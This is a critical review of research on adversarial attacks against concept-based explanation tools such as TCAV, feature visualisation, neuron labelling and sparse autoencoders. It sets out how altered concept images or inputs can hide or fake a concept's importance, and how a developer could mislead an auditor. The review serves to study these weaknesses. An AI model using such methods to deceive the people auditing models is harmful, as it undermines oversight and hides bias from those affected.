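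The attacker gained nothing by aiming at the layer that the analyst examined. When the analyst examined mixed3a, all five attacks on other hidden layers lowered the score at least slightly more than the attack on mixed3a did. At each of the other three layers examined, four of the five attacks on other layers lowered the score more than the attack on that layer did. Many of these differences are within the margins of error, so they do not prove that it is better to aim elsewhere, and Brown and Kvinge say only that the attack worked comparably well in many cases when aimed at a different layer. An analyst therefore cannot escape the attack by switching among these four layers. This result is odd for an attack that minimises a distance at one particular layer, and it suggests that closeness to the target does not determine the score. The turn of the CAV described above would be consistent with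 this, since the optimisation does not control it.

The intervals also became wider. At mixed3b, for example, the margin grew from 0.01 with unaltered images to about 0.10 after the attacks on hidden layers. The CAV therefore depended more on which random photographs the analyst used, as expected when a probe can no longer use the main difference between its two sets. The attack on the class scores was an exception, with margins of only 0.02 or 0.03.

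All these intervals account only for variation from the choice of random images. The attack might be more or less effective with a different set of 40 concept images.

### What random noise does by itself

Brown and Kvinge also added Gaussian noise to the concept images, without trying to steer the activations. At mixed4a and mixed4b, the scores stayed within the margin of error. At mixed3a, the score fell by 0.08, a fifth of the drop from the attack on that layer.

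At mixed3b, by contrast, noise alone lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62, while the attack on that layer lowered it to 0.39. More than half of the attack's apparent effect there could therefore come from any disturbance of the images. Steering the activations lowered the score by a further 0.23, which is similar to the drop at mixed4b.

Brown and Kvinge conclude from the noise results that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker, and probably also vulnerable to natural differences between the concept images and the training images. Their figures support this for one of the four layers, and weakly for a second. They do not say how strong the noise was, so it may have changed the pixels by less than the attack did. That would make the comparison too favourable to the attack.

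The score may drop at mixed3b because the CAV points partly towards "noisy". If all the concept images are grainy and none of the random photographs are, the probe can separate the two sets partly by grain. Adding the same noise to the random photographs would test this, because grain would then no longer distinguish the sets, but Brown and Kvinge did not try it. The explanation is incomplete, since mixed3a is closer to the pixels and should respond to grain at least as strongly, yet its score hardly moved.

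In a single run, the choice of random images can change the score as much as the attack does. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the software library that Brown and Kvinge used, applies TCAV to stripes and zebras on the same kind of network. At one layer, the magnitude score for "striped" was 2.20 with one set of 120 random photographs and 1.08 with another. An analyst who trained only one probe before the attack and one after it could not tell whether the attack or the choice of random images had halved the score. Brown and Kvinge avoided this by averaging over 70 random sets.

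### What a score of 0.3 means

A drop from 0.7 to 0.3 is a large change in the explanation, but whether stripes now count as unimportant depends on the score a neutral concept would get. That score can't be determined from the published figures because two versions of the magnitude score are in use.

In the text of their paper, Brown and Kvinge use the plain average, for which 0 is neutral. They computed it with Captum, however, and Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* page gives a different formula:

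magnitude score = (sum of the positive sensitivities) / (sum of the sizes of all sensitivities)

This version always lies between 0 and 1. A concept that pushes the class score up as much as it pushes it down gets 0.5. Captum's current source code computes the plain average, contrary to the library's documentation. Brown and Kvinge's zebra scores all lie between 0 and 1, which fits the ratio but does not rule out the average. The averages in the tutorial are larger than 1, but they come from later layers and a different way of computing gradients.

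If the scores are averages, every attacked score in the table is still clearly positive, even at the lower end of its interval. The attacks aimed at the layer being examined reduced the score by 38 to 58 per cent. Stripes would appear less influential, but an analyst would probably still conclude that they influence the classifier, unless random concepts also scored around 0.3.

If the scores are ratios, the attack reversed the apparent effect of stripes. All four unaltered scores and all four noise scores are above 0.5, while every attacked score is below it. For 25 of the 28 attacked scores, the whole interval is below 0.5. A score of 0.9 means that the positive sensitivities add up to nine times the negative ones, and a score of 0.39 means that they add up to about two thirds of them. A score below 0.5 would therefore imply that stripes make the network less likely to predict a zebra.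 That is false if the network does rely on stripes, and arguably worse than calling them irrelevant, but it is not strictly a false negative.

Neither version puts the attacked scores at the neutral value. Comparing them with scores for random concepts would show how an analyst would classify them, but Brown and Kvinge's table of zebra scores includes neither random concepts nor p-values.

The concept might still pass the usual test for importance after such an attack. The Captum tutorial pairs the striped images with several random sets, trains a probe for each pair, and compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for the random images. In each pair, the CAV for the random images is the striped CAV reversed, so if "striped" has an average sensitivity of 1.75, the random set has −1.75. The tutorial treats a concept as important if the two groups of scores differ with p below 0.05. Because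 the test is two-sided, a concept with consistently negative sensitivities also passes. An analyst who reads only the p-value would therefore still find stripes important, while one who reads the score would think that stripes count against the class.

The α-TCAV method of Schnoor and colleagues would remove part of this ambiguity. One of its settings turns the score into a calibrated probability that the concept positively influences the output, so 0.5 has a fixed meaning.

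Brown and Kvinge have better evidence of a false negative for an analyst who ranks concepts. After the attack, "dotted" scored higher than "striped" for the class "zebra" in a direct comparison.

### Snakes and birds

Brown and Kvinge plotted the scores for "scaly" at each layer for the four snake classes. The attack lowered the importance of scales for all four. For the green snake, the score fell only marginally at mixed3b but a great deal at mixed4a. They conclude that the attack's success depends on the class, the concept and the layer.

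The concept images and their alterations do not depend on the snake, so at a given layer TCAV uses the same "scaly" CAVs for all four classes, and only the gradients differ. The attack turns or shortens these CAVs, but a turn lowers a snake's TCAV score only if it takes the CAV away from the direction in which that snake's class score rises. For the green snake at mixed3b, it apparently did not. An attacker who needs to hide a concept's influence on one particular class would have to check the result, because the optimisation never uses the class's gradient.

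The bird experiments cover far more pairs, 280 in total. Brown and Kvinge combined each of 70 species with four attributes: a red main colour and three bill shapes (all-purpose, needle and spatulate, meaning spoon-like). They plotted the scores for three concepts and one species, Brewer's blackbird, and report that the attack changed the explanation significantly.

This result is weaker evidence for false negatives than the zebra result. Brewer's blackbird is dark, and its bill looks like neither a needle nor a spoon, so only one of the four attributes fits it. At least two of the three plotted concepts must therefore be features the bird lacks. A classifier might use a missing feature as evidence against the species, or it might ignore the feature. In the first case, an accurate score would be unfavourable, and an attack that hid the concept would move the score towards neutral, which could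 mean upwards. The bird result meets Brown and Kvinge's definition of success in the untargeted attack, which is a large change in either direction, but it does not show that the attack hid something the classifier relied on.

### Whether the classifier relies on the concept

All of this assumes that InceptionV1 uses stripes to recognise zebras and scales to recognise snakes, which Brown and Kvinge did not test separately.

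The assumption is reasonable for zebras. The Captum tutorial found positive sensitivity to stripes in 98 to 100 per cent of 50 zebra photographs, at three layers and with two different random sets. Stripes also scored far higher than dots and zigzags in a direct comparison. However, the tutorial used the same method, so its results would repeat any mistake that TCAV makes about stripes. For instance, the CAV might point towards strong contrast between black and white, which striped textures and zebras share.

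High scores on unaltered images are also less reliable than they look. He and colleagues report that "dotted" and "zigzagged", concepts they regard as irrelevant to the class "zebra", score high for it at some layers of common ImageNet classifiers. Adding a little noise to the concept images was enough to lower the 0.90 score for stripes at mixed3b by almost a third, so that score is a poor measure of how much the network depends on stripes.

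The assumption is harder to defend for snakes. Scales may help a network tell a snake from a garden hose, but all four species have them, so they are of little use in telling a king snake from a water snake. The network could use colour and pattern for that. A high score for "scaly" would then reflect what the species have in common, and it is unclear how high an accurate score for any one species should be.

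A direct test would measure the causal concept effect of stripes by removing them from zebra photographs and changing nothing else. A large effect would show that a low TCAV score after the attack is wrong. Without that test, the zebra experiment firmly supports a narrower claim, that changing pixel values by at most 8 levels in 40 images can cut a concept's reported importance by about half or reverse its sign without any change to the classifier.

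## Experiments that make an unused concept look important

To make an unused concept look important, an attacker moves its images towards a concept that the classifier does rely on. This is the targeted version of Brown and Kvinge's attack, and it differs from the untargeted version in a single term. Where the untargeted attack pulls the activations of each concept image towards the average of unrelated images, the targeted attack uses μT, the average activation of images that show the target concept:

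minimise over δ: ‖f(x + δ) − μT‖, where no pixel value changes by more than ε

The limit of 8 levels per pixel value and the optimisation method stay the same. In the paper's main example, the activations of Pembroke Welsh corgi photographs end up closer to those of honeycombed textures.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that a concept the network doesn't use should receive a low TCAV score. This holds only if the CAV points towards the right concept.

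### How far the images have to move

For a mean-difference CAV, the effect of a partial move is easy to work out. Suppose the attack moves the concept images' average activation a fraction t of the way to the target. The new average is (1 − t)μc + tμT, and subtracting the non-concept mean gives

attacked CAV = (1 − t) × original CAV + t × CAV of the target concept

Taking the dot product with the gradient gives the same relation for the scores:

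attacked S = (1 − t) × original S + t × S of the target concept

In the two-dimensional example, the dotted images have a score of 0 and the striped images have a score of 2. Moving the dotted images halfway to the striped ones gives the CAV (1, 1) and a score of 1. If the analyst scales the CAV to unit length, the score is 0.71, compared with 1 for real stripes.

The sign score can change after a much smaller move. If a concept has a sensitivity of −0.5 for a photograph and the target concept has a sensitivity of 2, the attacked sensitivity becomes positive once t exceeds 0.2. If the concept's sensitivity is exactly 0, any move towards the target is enough. Hiding a concept from the sign score is harder, because shortening a CAV without changing its direction doesn't change the sign of the sensitivity. Sign scores may therefore be more vulnerable to false positives than to false negatives,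 although a trained probe may not follow these formulas exactly.

### Corgis, dumbbells and bubbles

To test the targeted attack, Brown and Kvinge chose three concepts that nobody would expect to matter to the class "honeycomb": corgi, dumbbell and bubbly. The corgi and dumbbell images came from ImageNet, and the bubbly images came from the Describable Textures Dataset. In each test, the target concept was the texture "honeycombed" and the network was InceptionV1.

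Brown and Kvinge write that all three concepts scored higher after the attack than before it at each of the six layers plotted, from mixed3a to mixed4d. They conclude that an analyst would take all three to be important for recognising honeycombs. They give the scores only as a plot, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the size of each rise has to be estimated by eye.

A higher score doesn't by itself establish a false positive, because the score may have started below neutral. Corgi and dumbbell are also classes of the network. If the analyst measures the honeycomb score as a probability, making an image more like a corgi will tend to make "honeycomb" less likely, because the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. The correct score for "corgi" would then be unfavourable, and an attack that raised it to neutral would distort the explanation without producing a false positive.

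The network may well use some features of bubbles to recognise honeycombs, because foam and honeycomb both consist of rounded cells packed closely together. If it does, the attack on "bubbly" exaggerated a real influence. The corgi and dumbbell experiments are therefore clearer examples of attacks making an unused concept look important.

The plot also leaves out the score for "honeycombed" itself. The stated aim of a targeted attack is to make one concept's explanation match another's, so without that score it is unclear how close the attack came. He and colleagues give a rough idea of what "honeycombed" would score. In their tests on GoogLeNet, the same architecture, it had an average sign score of 0.84 across layers for the class "honeycomb", while "paisley", a concept they consider unrelated, had 0.46. These figures support the choice of target, but they can't be compared with magnitude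 scores.

The experiment covers only three concepts, all with the same class, target and network. At each layer, the attack pulls all three sets of images towards the same point, and TCAV then multiplies the resulting CAVs by the same gradients. If the class "honeycomb" is easy to manipulate, all three attacks will be more likely to succeed. It probably is, since the target, "honeycombed", is almost the same as the class. An attacker could do something similar for other classes by using photographs of the class itself as the target, without having to find out which concepts the classifier relies on.

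### Dots that score like stripes

When He and colleagues repeated the targeted attack in 2025, they measured its effect on ordinary TCAV as well as on their own method. They pushed images of "dotted" towards "striped" at layer mixed5a of GoogLeNet and examined the class "zebra". Their sign scores, unlike the honeycomb results, are available as numbers:

| Sign score for "dotted" and the class "zebra" | Before the attack | After the attack |
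|---|---|---|
| At mixed5a, the attacked layer | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Average over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 |

This is the clearest example of a false positive from altered concept images, because the starting value is what an irrelevant concept should produce. At 0.52, moving the activations towards "dotted" raises the zebra score for about half of the zebra photographs. At 0.96, it raises the score for nearly all of them. At least 44% of the photographs must have switched from a zero or negative sensitivity to a positive one, although the photographs and the network stayed the same.

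Sign scores near 0.5 are unstable, but an unlucky choice of random photographs probably does not explain the score of 0.96. He and colleagues used 50 images for each concept and ten sets of 50 random photographs. If 0.96 is the average over ten runs, no run can have scored much below 0.6, even if the other nine were perfect. The choice of concept images could still have affected the score, and the paper reports no margins of error for the attack. It shows examples of the altered images but does not state how much the pixels were allowed to change.

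He and colleagues attacked only mixed5a, yet the average score over layers rose by 0.29. GoogLeNet has nine blocks of this kind. If the average covers all nine, the attacked block accounts for only about 0.05 of the rise, and the scores for the other eight rose by about 0.27 each on average. The honeycomb experiment could not show this effect on other layers, because each layer's score came from an attack aimed at that layer. As with the untargeted attack, the attacker would not have to guess which layer the analyst would use.

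Before the attack, "striped" had an average score of 0.78 across the layers and "zigzagged" had 0.65. The attack raised "dotted" above "zigzagged" and closed about 90% of its gap with "striped". An analyst ranking the three textures by average score would put dots just behind stripes.

With untouched images, He and colleagues found high scores at mixed4e for every concept they tested with the class "zebra". The attack gave dots a similarly high score at mixed5a.

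A real concept can also score lower than the fake one. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, computed scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. Moving towards "dog" raised the class score about 70 per cent of the time for dog breeds and close to 50 per cent of the time for most other classes. The comparison with the zebra experiment is loose because the network and test images differ, but a threshold high enough to reject the attacked dots would also reject "dog" as a concept for recognising dog breeds.

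### How hiding stripes changes the ranking

An attacker can make a concept look more important than it is without touching its images. Relative TCAV, which contrasts one concept with another instead of with random photographs, makes this possible. For a mean-difference CAV, the relative score is the difference between two ordinary scores:

relative S of dotted against striped = S of dotted − S of striped

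Anything that lowers the score for "striped" raises the relative score for "dotted" by the same amount.

Brown and Kvinge tried this on InceptionV1 with the class "zebra" and the layers mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed4e. Before the attack, "striped" was more important than both "dotted" and "zigzagged", as expected. After they applied the untargeted attack to the striped images alone, "dotted" was far more important than "striped" at all three layers. "Zigzagged" was also more important than "striped", clearly at mixed4c and slightly at the other two.

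An analyst suspicious of this result would probably inspect the dotted images first, since dots ranked surprisingly high. They would find those images untouched, because the manipulated images are in the folder for the concept that ranked lower.

The reversal is larger than the formula suggests. In the two-dimensional example, the relative score of "dotted" is −2 before the attack and −0.2 after the striped images have moved 90 per cent of the way to the random ones, so stripes still score higher. The relative score can become positive only if dots themselves raise the zebra score or the altered stripes lower it. The first explanation fits the high score for "dotted" that He and colleagues found at mixed4e. The second fits the zebra scores from the untargeted attack if those are ratios. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

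The experiment is stronger evidence of a false ranking than of a false positive about dots, because "dots matter more than stripes" can be false even if dots have some influence on the zebra score.

### A mislabelled direction or a false explanation

After a successful targeted attack, the CAV labelled "corgi" points largely towards "honeycombed". The network does use that direction to recognise honeycombs, and TCAV measures its influence correctly, but the label "corgi" is wrong.

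One is to blame the data. If an assistant had accidentally swapped the labels on the corgi and honeycombed folders, TCAV would also have given "corgi" a high score, and few people would call the method broken. Any method that learns what a word means from examples will go wrong if the examples are wrong. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) warns that even in ordinary use, explanations can depend heavily on the probe dataset, the labelled images used to compute them. In its example, 37 concepts explain a scene classifier's prediction of "bedroom", and their weights come from comparing the classifier's predictions with the labels in that dataset. On this view, laboratories should protect their concept images as they protect their training data, and TCAV needs no repair.

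The other is to blame the method, and here the comparison with swapped folders no longer holds. Anyone who opened a swapped folder would see honeycombs instead of dogs. After the attack, the folder labelled "corgi" still contains photographs of corgis, and the label is correct because a human-understandable concept is defined only by what people see in the picture. TCAV is supposed to find the direction in the network that corresponds to what people see, but it found a different direction even though the pictures were correctly labelled.

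*Probing the Probes* strengthens this argument by showing that CAVs can mislead even when nobody attacks them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained ordinary probes on a ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, such as "car" and "horse", using 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. For each concept, they then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to recognise these false positives, so none of its training images contained the concept. On new images, the second probes still detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

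The two CAVs for each concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). By comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two different things found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary CAV for "car" responded partly to roads and vegetation. A CAV's label can therefore be partly wrong even when every image is genuine, as with the CAV for "cat" that lay close to "white".

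An attacked CAV does not always have a correct label to restore. If the attack moves the corgi images only halfway, the CAV is a mixture of "corgi" and "honeycombed", and neither word describes it. In the worst-case attack of Schnoor and colleagues, an optimiser chooses the vector only for the signs it produces, so the vector may not match any human concept.

Blaming the data would be reasonable if people used TCAV only to describe the particular images it was given. But they also use it to make general statements, such as "corgis matter to how this classifier recognises honeycombs", which should hold for other photographs of corgis. This one presumably holds only for the altered photographs, so it is a false explanation even though the calculation contains no error. The attacker could produce it because they had access to the images and TCAV relies on only a few dozen examples.

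### Which direction has the stronger evidence

Brown and Kvinge put much more work into hiding concepts than into making unused ones look important:

| | Hiding a used concept | Making an unused concept look important |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class, ImageNet networks | 6 | 3, plus 1 from He and colleagues |
| Pairs of concept and class, bird classifier | 280 | None |
| Results available as numbers | "Striped" for "zebra", four layers | "Dotted" for "zebra", one layer and an average |
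| Comparison with random noise | Yes, for "striped" | No |

The missing noise comparison matters because noise alone had a large effect on "striped" at one layer. Noise might also raise the score of a concept that starts near neutral, and nobody has shown how much of the rise for corgis or dots would remain after subtracting that effect. The effect would have to be very large to explain a rise from 0.52 to 0.96.

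The evidence for false positives is better, partly because it comes from two separate research groups, who used different concepts and different versions of the score. It is also easier to interpret, at least in the zebra case, where the score moved from the neutral value almost to the top of the scale. The attacked scores for "striped" are harder to interpret because it is uncertain which formula produced them.

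Like the experiments on stripes, these depend on an untested assumption, here that the network ignores the attacked concept. This seems safe for corgis and honeycombs, since it is hard to see how the training photographs could have taught a network that corgis are a sign of honeycombs. It is less safe for dots and zebras, because the scores at mixed4e were already high before any attack. Pasting dots onto photographs of zebras and measuring the change in the zebra score would help test the assumption in that case.

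## Whether the attacks carry over to other networks and tools, and what access they need

In the experiments on stripes and corgis, the attacker had a copy of the network that the analyst would study. If a company keeps its classifier private, an outside attacker has to prepare the altered concept images using a different network trained for a similar task, and those images may not mislead an analyst who studies the company's classifier.

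### Other layers and other networks

Within InceptionV1, images altered to attack one layer also lowered the score for "striped" at the other layers tested when pixel values could change by up to 8 levels. In *Brittle Interpretations*, the first version of their paper, Brown and Kvinge (2021) allowed changes of only up to 4 levels, and the attack carried over much less well. At mixed3b, attacks aimed at other layers lowered the score by 0.28 to 0.39, but random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as an attack on the class scores lowered it by 0.27. At mixed3a, mixed4a and mixed4b, 14 of the 15 changes from attacks aimed at other layers were within the margins of error. The smaller pixel limit may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because the first version also used fewer random images, which tends to widen the margins.

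In the first version, Brown and Kvinge also tested whether an attack designed on one network works on another. They altered the striped images using InceptionV1 and then ran TCAV on a ResNet-18, with both networks trained on ImageNet. In the first of ResNet-18's four main blocks of layers, attacks aimed at any of seven InceptionV1 layers lowered the TCAV score considerably. In the third block, the drops were smaller, and one attack raised the score. The attacks had little effect in the second and fourth blocks. Brown and Kvinge suggest that the two networks compute similar basic features in their early layers, but admit that this doesn't explain why the effect disappears in the second block and returns in the third.

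In the final version, Brown and Kvinge replaced ResNet-18 with two other ImageNet networks, MobileNetV2 (a compact network designed for phones) and a Vision Transformer. They examined three layers of MobileNetV2 and five blocks of the transformer. According to the paper's text, the score for "striped" fell significantly in all of them except block 4 of the transformer, but the plot's caption describes every layer shown as no longer sensitive to stripes. The transformer result is more surprising than the MobileNetV2 result, because a transformer processes images quite differently from InceptionV1. The larger pixel limit may explain why these attacks carried over better than the ones on ResNet-18.

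The three MobileNetV2 layers were the ones where the sign score already showed sensitivity to stripes, which is a reasonable choice because an attacker has nothing to hide at the other layers. But Brown and Kvinge do not describe a noise comparison for either network. Noise alone cut the score substantially at one layer of InceptionV1, so any disturbance of the images could cause part of the drop on the other networks.

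These tests only cover hiding a concept, for one pair of concept and class, and all the networks were trained on the same photographs. Making corgis look important on an unfamiliar network is probably harder, because the altered images have to end up near a particular point in that network's activations, whereas hiding stripes only requires moving the images away from where they were.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

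Brown and Kvinge also tested their altered images on a tool that produces pictures instead of scores. Feature visualisation shows what a single neuron responds to. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. The result can be confusing if the neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as boats and cats' legs. Faceted feature visualisation, which Gabriel Goh and colleagues introduced in 2021, steers the picture towards one concept at a time by adding a second term:

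maximise over x: n(x) + v · (a(x) ⊙ ∇n(x))

Here n(x) is the neuron's activation for the picture x, a(x) the activations of a layer, ∇n(x) the neuron's gradient, and v the CAV. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each activation times its gradient estimates how much that activation contributes to the neuron's response, and the CAV determines which contributions count towards the bonus. If two activations contribute 3 and 1, a CAV of (1, 0) adds a bonus of 3 and a CAV of (0, 1) adds 1. The optimiser therefore produces different pictures for different CAVs, so an attacker who can change the CAV can change the picture. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the analyst will use this tool or TCAV, because both get the concept from the same linear probe.

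Brown and Kvinge made five sets of pictures for all 1,760 channels in four layers of InceptionV1. (A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.) They made one set without a concept, two with clean striped images, one with noisy striped images, and one with striped images altered by an attack on mixed3b. They compared the sets using a variant of the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the mean and spread of another network's activations differ between two sets, and is 0 for identical sets.

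| | No concept | Clean run 1 | Clean run 2 | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean run 1** | 1.08 | | | |
| **Clean run 2** | 0.96 | 0.26 | | |
| **Noisy images** | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.14 | |
| **Attacked images** | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.36 |

The attacked pictures are about five times as far from the clean ones as the two clean runs are from each other. Brown and Kvinge correctly conclude that the attack changes the output far more than ordinary variation does. But the noisy pictures are almost as far from the clean ones, at 1.21 and 1.14, and the distance between attacked and noisy pictures is only 0.36. By this measure, an attacker gains little by steering the activations carefully instead of adding random noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tool is fragile, but weak evidence that this particular attack controls it.

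Both versions of the paper report the same distances, although the pixel limit doubled between them. The pictures probably come from the weaker attack, and the stronger one might differ more from noise.

The distance also doesn't measure whether a person would still recognise stripes. Brown and Kvinge computed it from an early block of the comparison network, where activations mostly reflect colours and simple textures. Their pictures for one neuron clearly look striped or dotted before the attack and like neither afterwards. But when they visualised attacked CAVs directly, without a neuron, the pictures still resembled the original concept apart from unnatural colours, so the altered images had evidently left some trace of the concept in the CAV.

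### Tools that label neurons

Another group of tools gives each neuron a label, such as "bus", without training a linear probe. Network Dissection uses a large collection of images, the probing dataset, in which people have outlined buses, beds and other concepts. It runs these images through the network and marks the regions where the neuron's activation is among its highest 0.5 per cent. It then gives the neuron the label whose outlines overlap most with the marked regions. MILAN, a later tool, writes a short description of the regions instead of choosing a label from a list.

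Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, attacked both tools through the probing dataset. To change one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed", they made small changes to the images that lowered the neuron's activation on buses and raised it on beds. They altered 2,532 of 63,296 images (4 per cent), and the label from Network Dissection changed when pixel values could move by up to 3 levels.

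They then altered less than 10 per cent of the images to attack neurons in several layers of VGG16, trained to recognise scenes, and ResNet-50, trained to recognise the ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage of attacked neurons whose Network Dissection label changed, for the first and last layers tested in each network.

| Network and layer | Any different label, up to 4 levels | Chosen label, up to 4 levels | Chosen label, up to 6 levels |
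|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, first | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| VGG16, last | 96 | 49 | 57 |
| ResNet-50, first | 76 | 21 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, last | 99 | 23 | 32 |

Removing a correct label was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The method works on one neuron at a time, so the 96 per cent figure does not mean that a single altered dataset relabelled nearly the whole layer. Someone who wanted to hide every neuron that responds to skin colour would have to combine many such changes, which might interfere with one another.

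The attack's advantage over random noise is much clearer here than for the pictures. In the last VGG16 layer, random noise that shifted every pixel value by about 5 levels changed 12.5 per cent of the labels, even though Srivastava and colleagues added it to all the images. MILAN was more fragile than Network Dissection, as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5 levels changed 29 per cent of its descriptions in that layer, compared with 6 per cent for Network Dissection.

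A neuron's label describes what the neuron responds to, not whether the classifier uses that neuron. A changed label is therefore a different kind of false explanation from a false TCAV score, although an analyst may well draw the same wrong conclusion from either.

In later work, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how far such labels depend on the probing dataset when nobody tampers with it. If a tool scores each concept by how often it agrees with the neuron, then with probability 1 − δ the scores for all k concepts are within the following distance of their true values:

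error ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.023. Yan and colleagues' framework also covers directions such as CAVs. But the guarantee assumes that the images are an independent random sample from the population of interest, and an altered dataset is not such a sample. They propose resampling the dataset to test a label's stability, but this would not reliably expose an attack because each resample contains roughly the same share of altered images.

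### Vision-language models and language models

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in newer kinds of models by altering the input being explained instead of the examples that define a concept. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. A heatmap can show how well each patch of the image matches a word. They altered images so that the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant region, such as the ground behind a bench, while the prediction stayed "bench".

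Images altered to mislead one of three CLIP models were also tested on the other two. The effect was measured by how much the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack overlapped, with 1 meaning no change. The overlap was between 0.44 and 0.58 on the model used to prepare the attack and between 0.59 and 0.86 on the others, so the attack usually lost much of its strength. Images altered for ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on ViT-B/16, but images altered for the larger ViT-L/14 hardly affected ViT-B/32.

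These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what an undirected change would do. In a separate test, Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the attack that steers the heatmap towards the chosen word. The overlap was 0.72, lower than the 0.79 for the full attack, but their text describes the opposite result, a negligible shift without that part. If the numbers are right, overlaps of about 0.8 on other models may not reflect any steering. The study also concerns heatmaps for a word, which don't measure how much a concept matters to a prediction.

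Sparse autoencoders are closer to concept-based explanations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, which researchers label with concepts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on three open language models by changing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word) in a short text. In their main experiment, on a model with 9 billion parameters, this left only 20 to 30 per cent of the most active features in place. When they targeted individual features instead, they could switch off about 90 per cent of them.

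Harmless changes have a large effect here too. Replacing one word with a synonym left only 66 to 73 per cent of the most active features in place. However, synonyms never switched any of the selected features on or off, so the designed attack affected single concepts in a way that ordinary variation did not.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the language model's activations to check whether the model itself had lost information, such as whether a text was harmful. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the attack. The features had therefore changed far more than the model's own representation of the text's main topic. The altered texts also affected other language models, but notably less.

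### What the attacker must have

For the token pushing attack, the attacker needs to be able to change the concept images, before or after the analyst collects them, and needs a copy of the classifier or a substitute model. The attacker doesn't need to see the photographs of the class under study or know which explanation method the analyst will use. With the larger pixel limit, the attacker doesn't need to know which layer the analyst will use either.

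An attacker can easily get a stand-in for a classifier of ordinary photographs, because anyone can download networks trained on ImageNet. For a hospital's private X-ray classifier, the attacker would need a network trained on similar X-rays, and nobody has tested whether the attack carries over between networks trained on different data.

Write access to the concept images is the harder condition to meet, because concept sets are small and an auditor can avoid tampered images by collecting new ones. But people share and reuse these images. Brown and Kvinge's textures came from a public collection, as did the images that Srivastava and colleagues used for Network Dissection. An auditor could collect new images of stripes in an afternoon, but new images of bone spurs require X-rays and a radiologist's time, so an auditor is more likely to accept a ready-made set.

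Srivastava and colleagues describe a case where the attacker has access from the start. An auditor who examines many kinds of models can't collect a dataset for each, so they ask the developer for one and inspect the images by eye. A developer with a biased model can then alter the images and has a reason to. Checking the classifier's accuracy on the supplied images would do little to reveal this, since the alterations lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent in their test with MILAN.

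This is the most plausible of the proposed scenarios because the developer owns the network and doesn't need to break in. The motive is familiar from other explanation methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research showing that people can hide discrimination behind explanations that look fair, known as fairwashing. A developer can also change the explanations through the classifier itself.

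A dishonest developer may not need to alter any pixels. If they supply the images, they can try many selections of genuine photographs and submit the one with the score that suits them best. This leaves no trace in the files, and the large differences between random sets in Captum's tutorial suggest that it could work quite well. The token pushing attack is more useful to someone who has to keep the existing images, for example because other people already know them.

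The harms described in this literature are hypothetical, such as Brown and Kvinge's example of stop signs and Babadi and Karimipour's example of a radiologist misled about pneumonia. None of these papers reports a case outside the laboratory. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a victim would have little reason to look for an attack that leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

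## Experiments that alter the image being classified

An attacker without access to the concept images may still be able to alter the image being classified, such as one patient's knee X-ray. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which compute the class from predicted concepts, are more vulnerable to this than TCAV because they produce a separate explanation for each image.

Such attacks can target the label, so that the classifier predicts the wrong class and any change in the explanation is a side effect. They can instead target the explanation, changing the reported concepts while keeping the predicted class the same.

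### Changing the concepts and keeping the class

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the explanations of CBMs. Let g(x) be the concept scores that the model predicts for image x. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that alters these scores as much as possible:

maximise over δ: difference between g(x) and g(x + δ), where the predicted class stays the same and no pixel value changes by more than ε

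The attack adjusts the pixels in small steps, each meant to change the concept scores while keeping the score of the original class high. It stops if the class changes or a pixel reaches the limit.

For concepts that are either present or absent, the model lists a concept if its score is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasure lowers the score of one listed concept until the model no longer lists it. Introduction raises the scores of unlisted concepts until the model lists them. Confounding does both at once.

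Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on three image collections. For handwritten digits, they defined 12 concepts, ten for the digit's identity and two for whether it contains straight or curved lines. The other two collections came from the original CBM study and were bird photographs with 112 attributes and knee X-rays with ten clinical features. Because the clinical features vary by degree, introducing a concept did not apply to them, and a feature counted as erased if its predicted value moved by more than 2.

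They drew 500 test images from each collection and skipped any that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Some models learned concepts and classes jointly, and others learned the concepts first and kept that stage fixed while learning the classes. The last column of the table shows models trained to resist the attacks.

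| Attack and measure | Images | Joint | Sequential | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: targeted concepts removed (%) | Digits | 67 | 44 | 18 |
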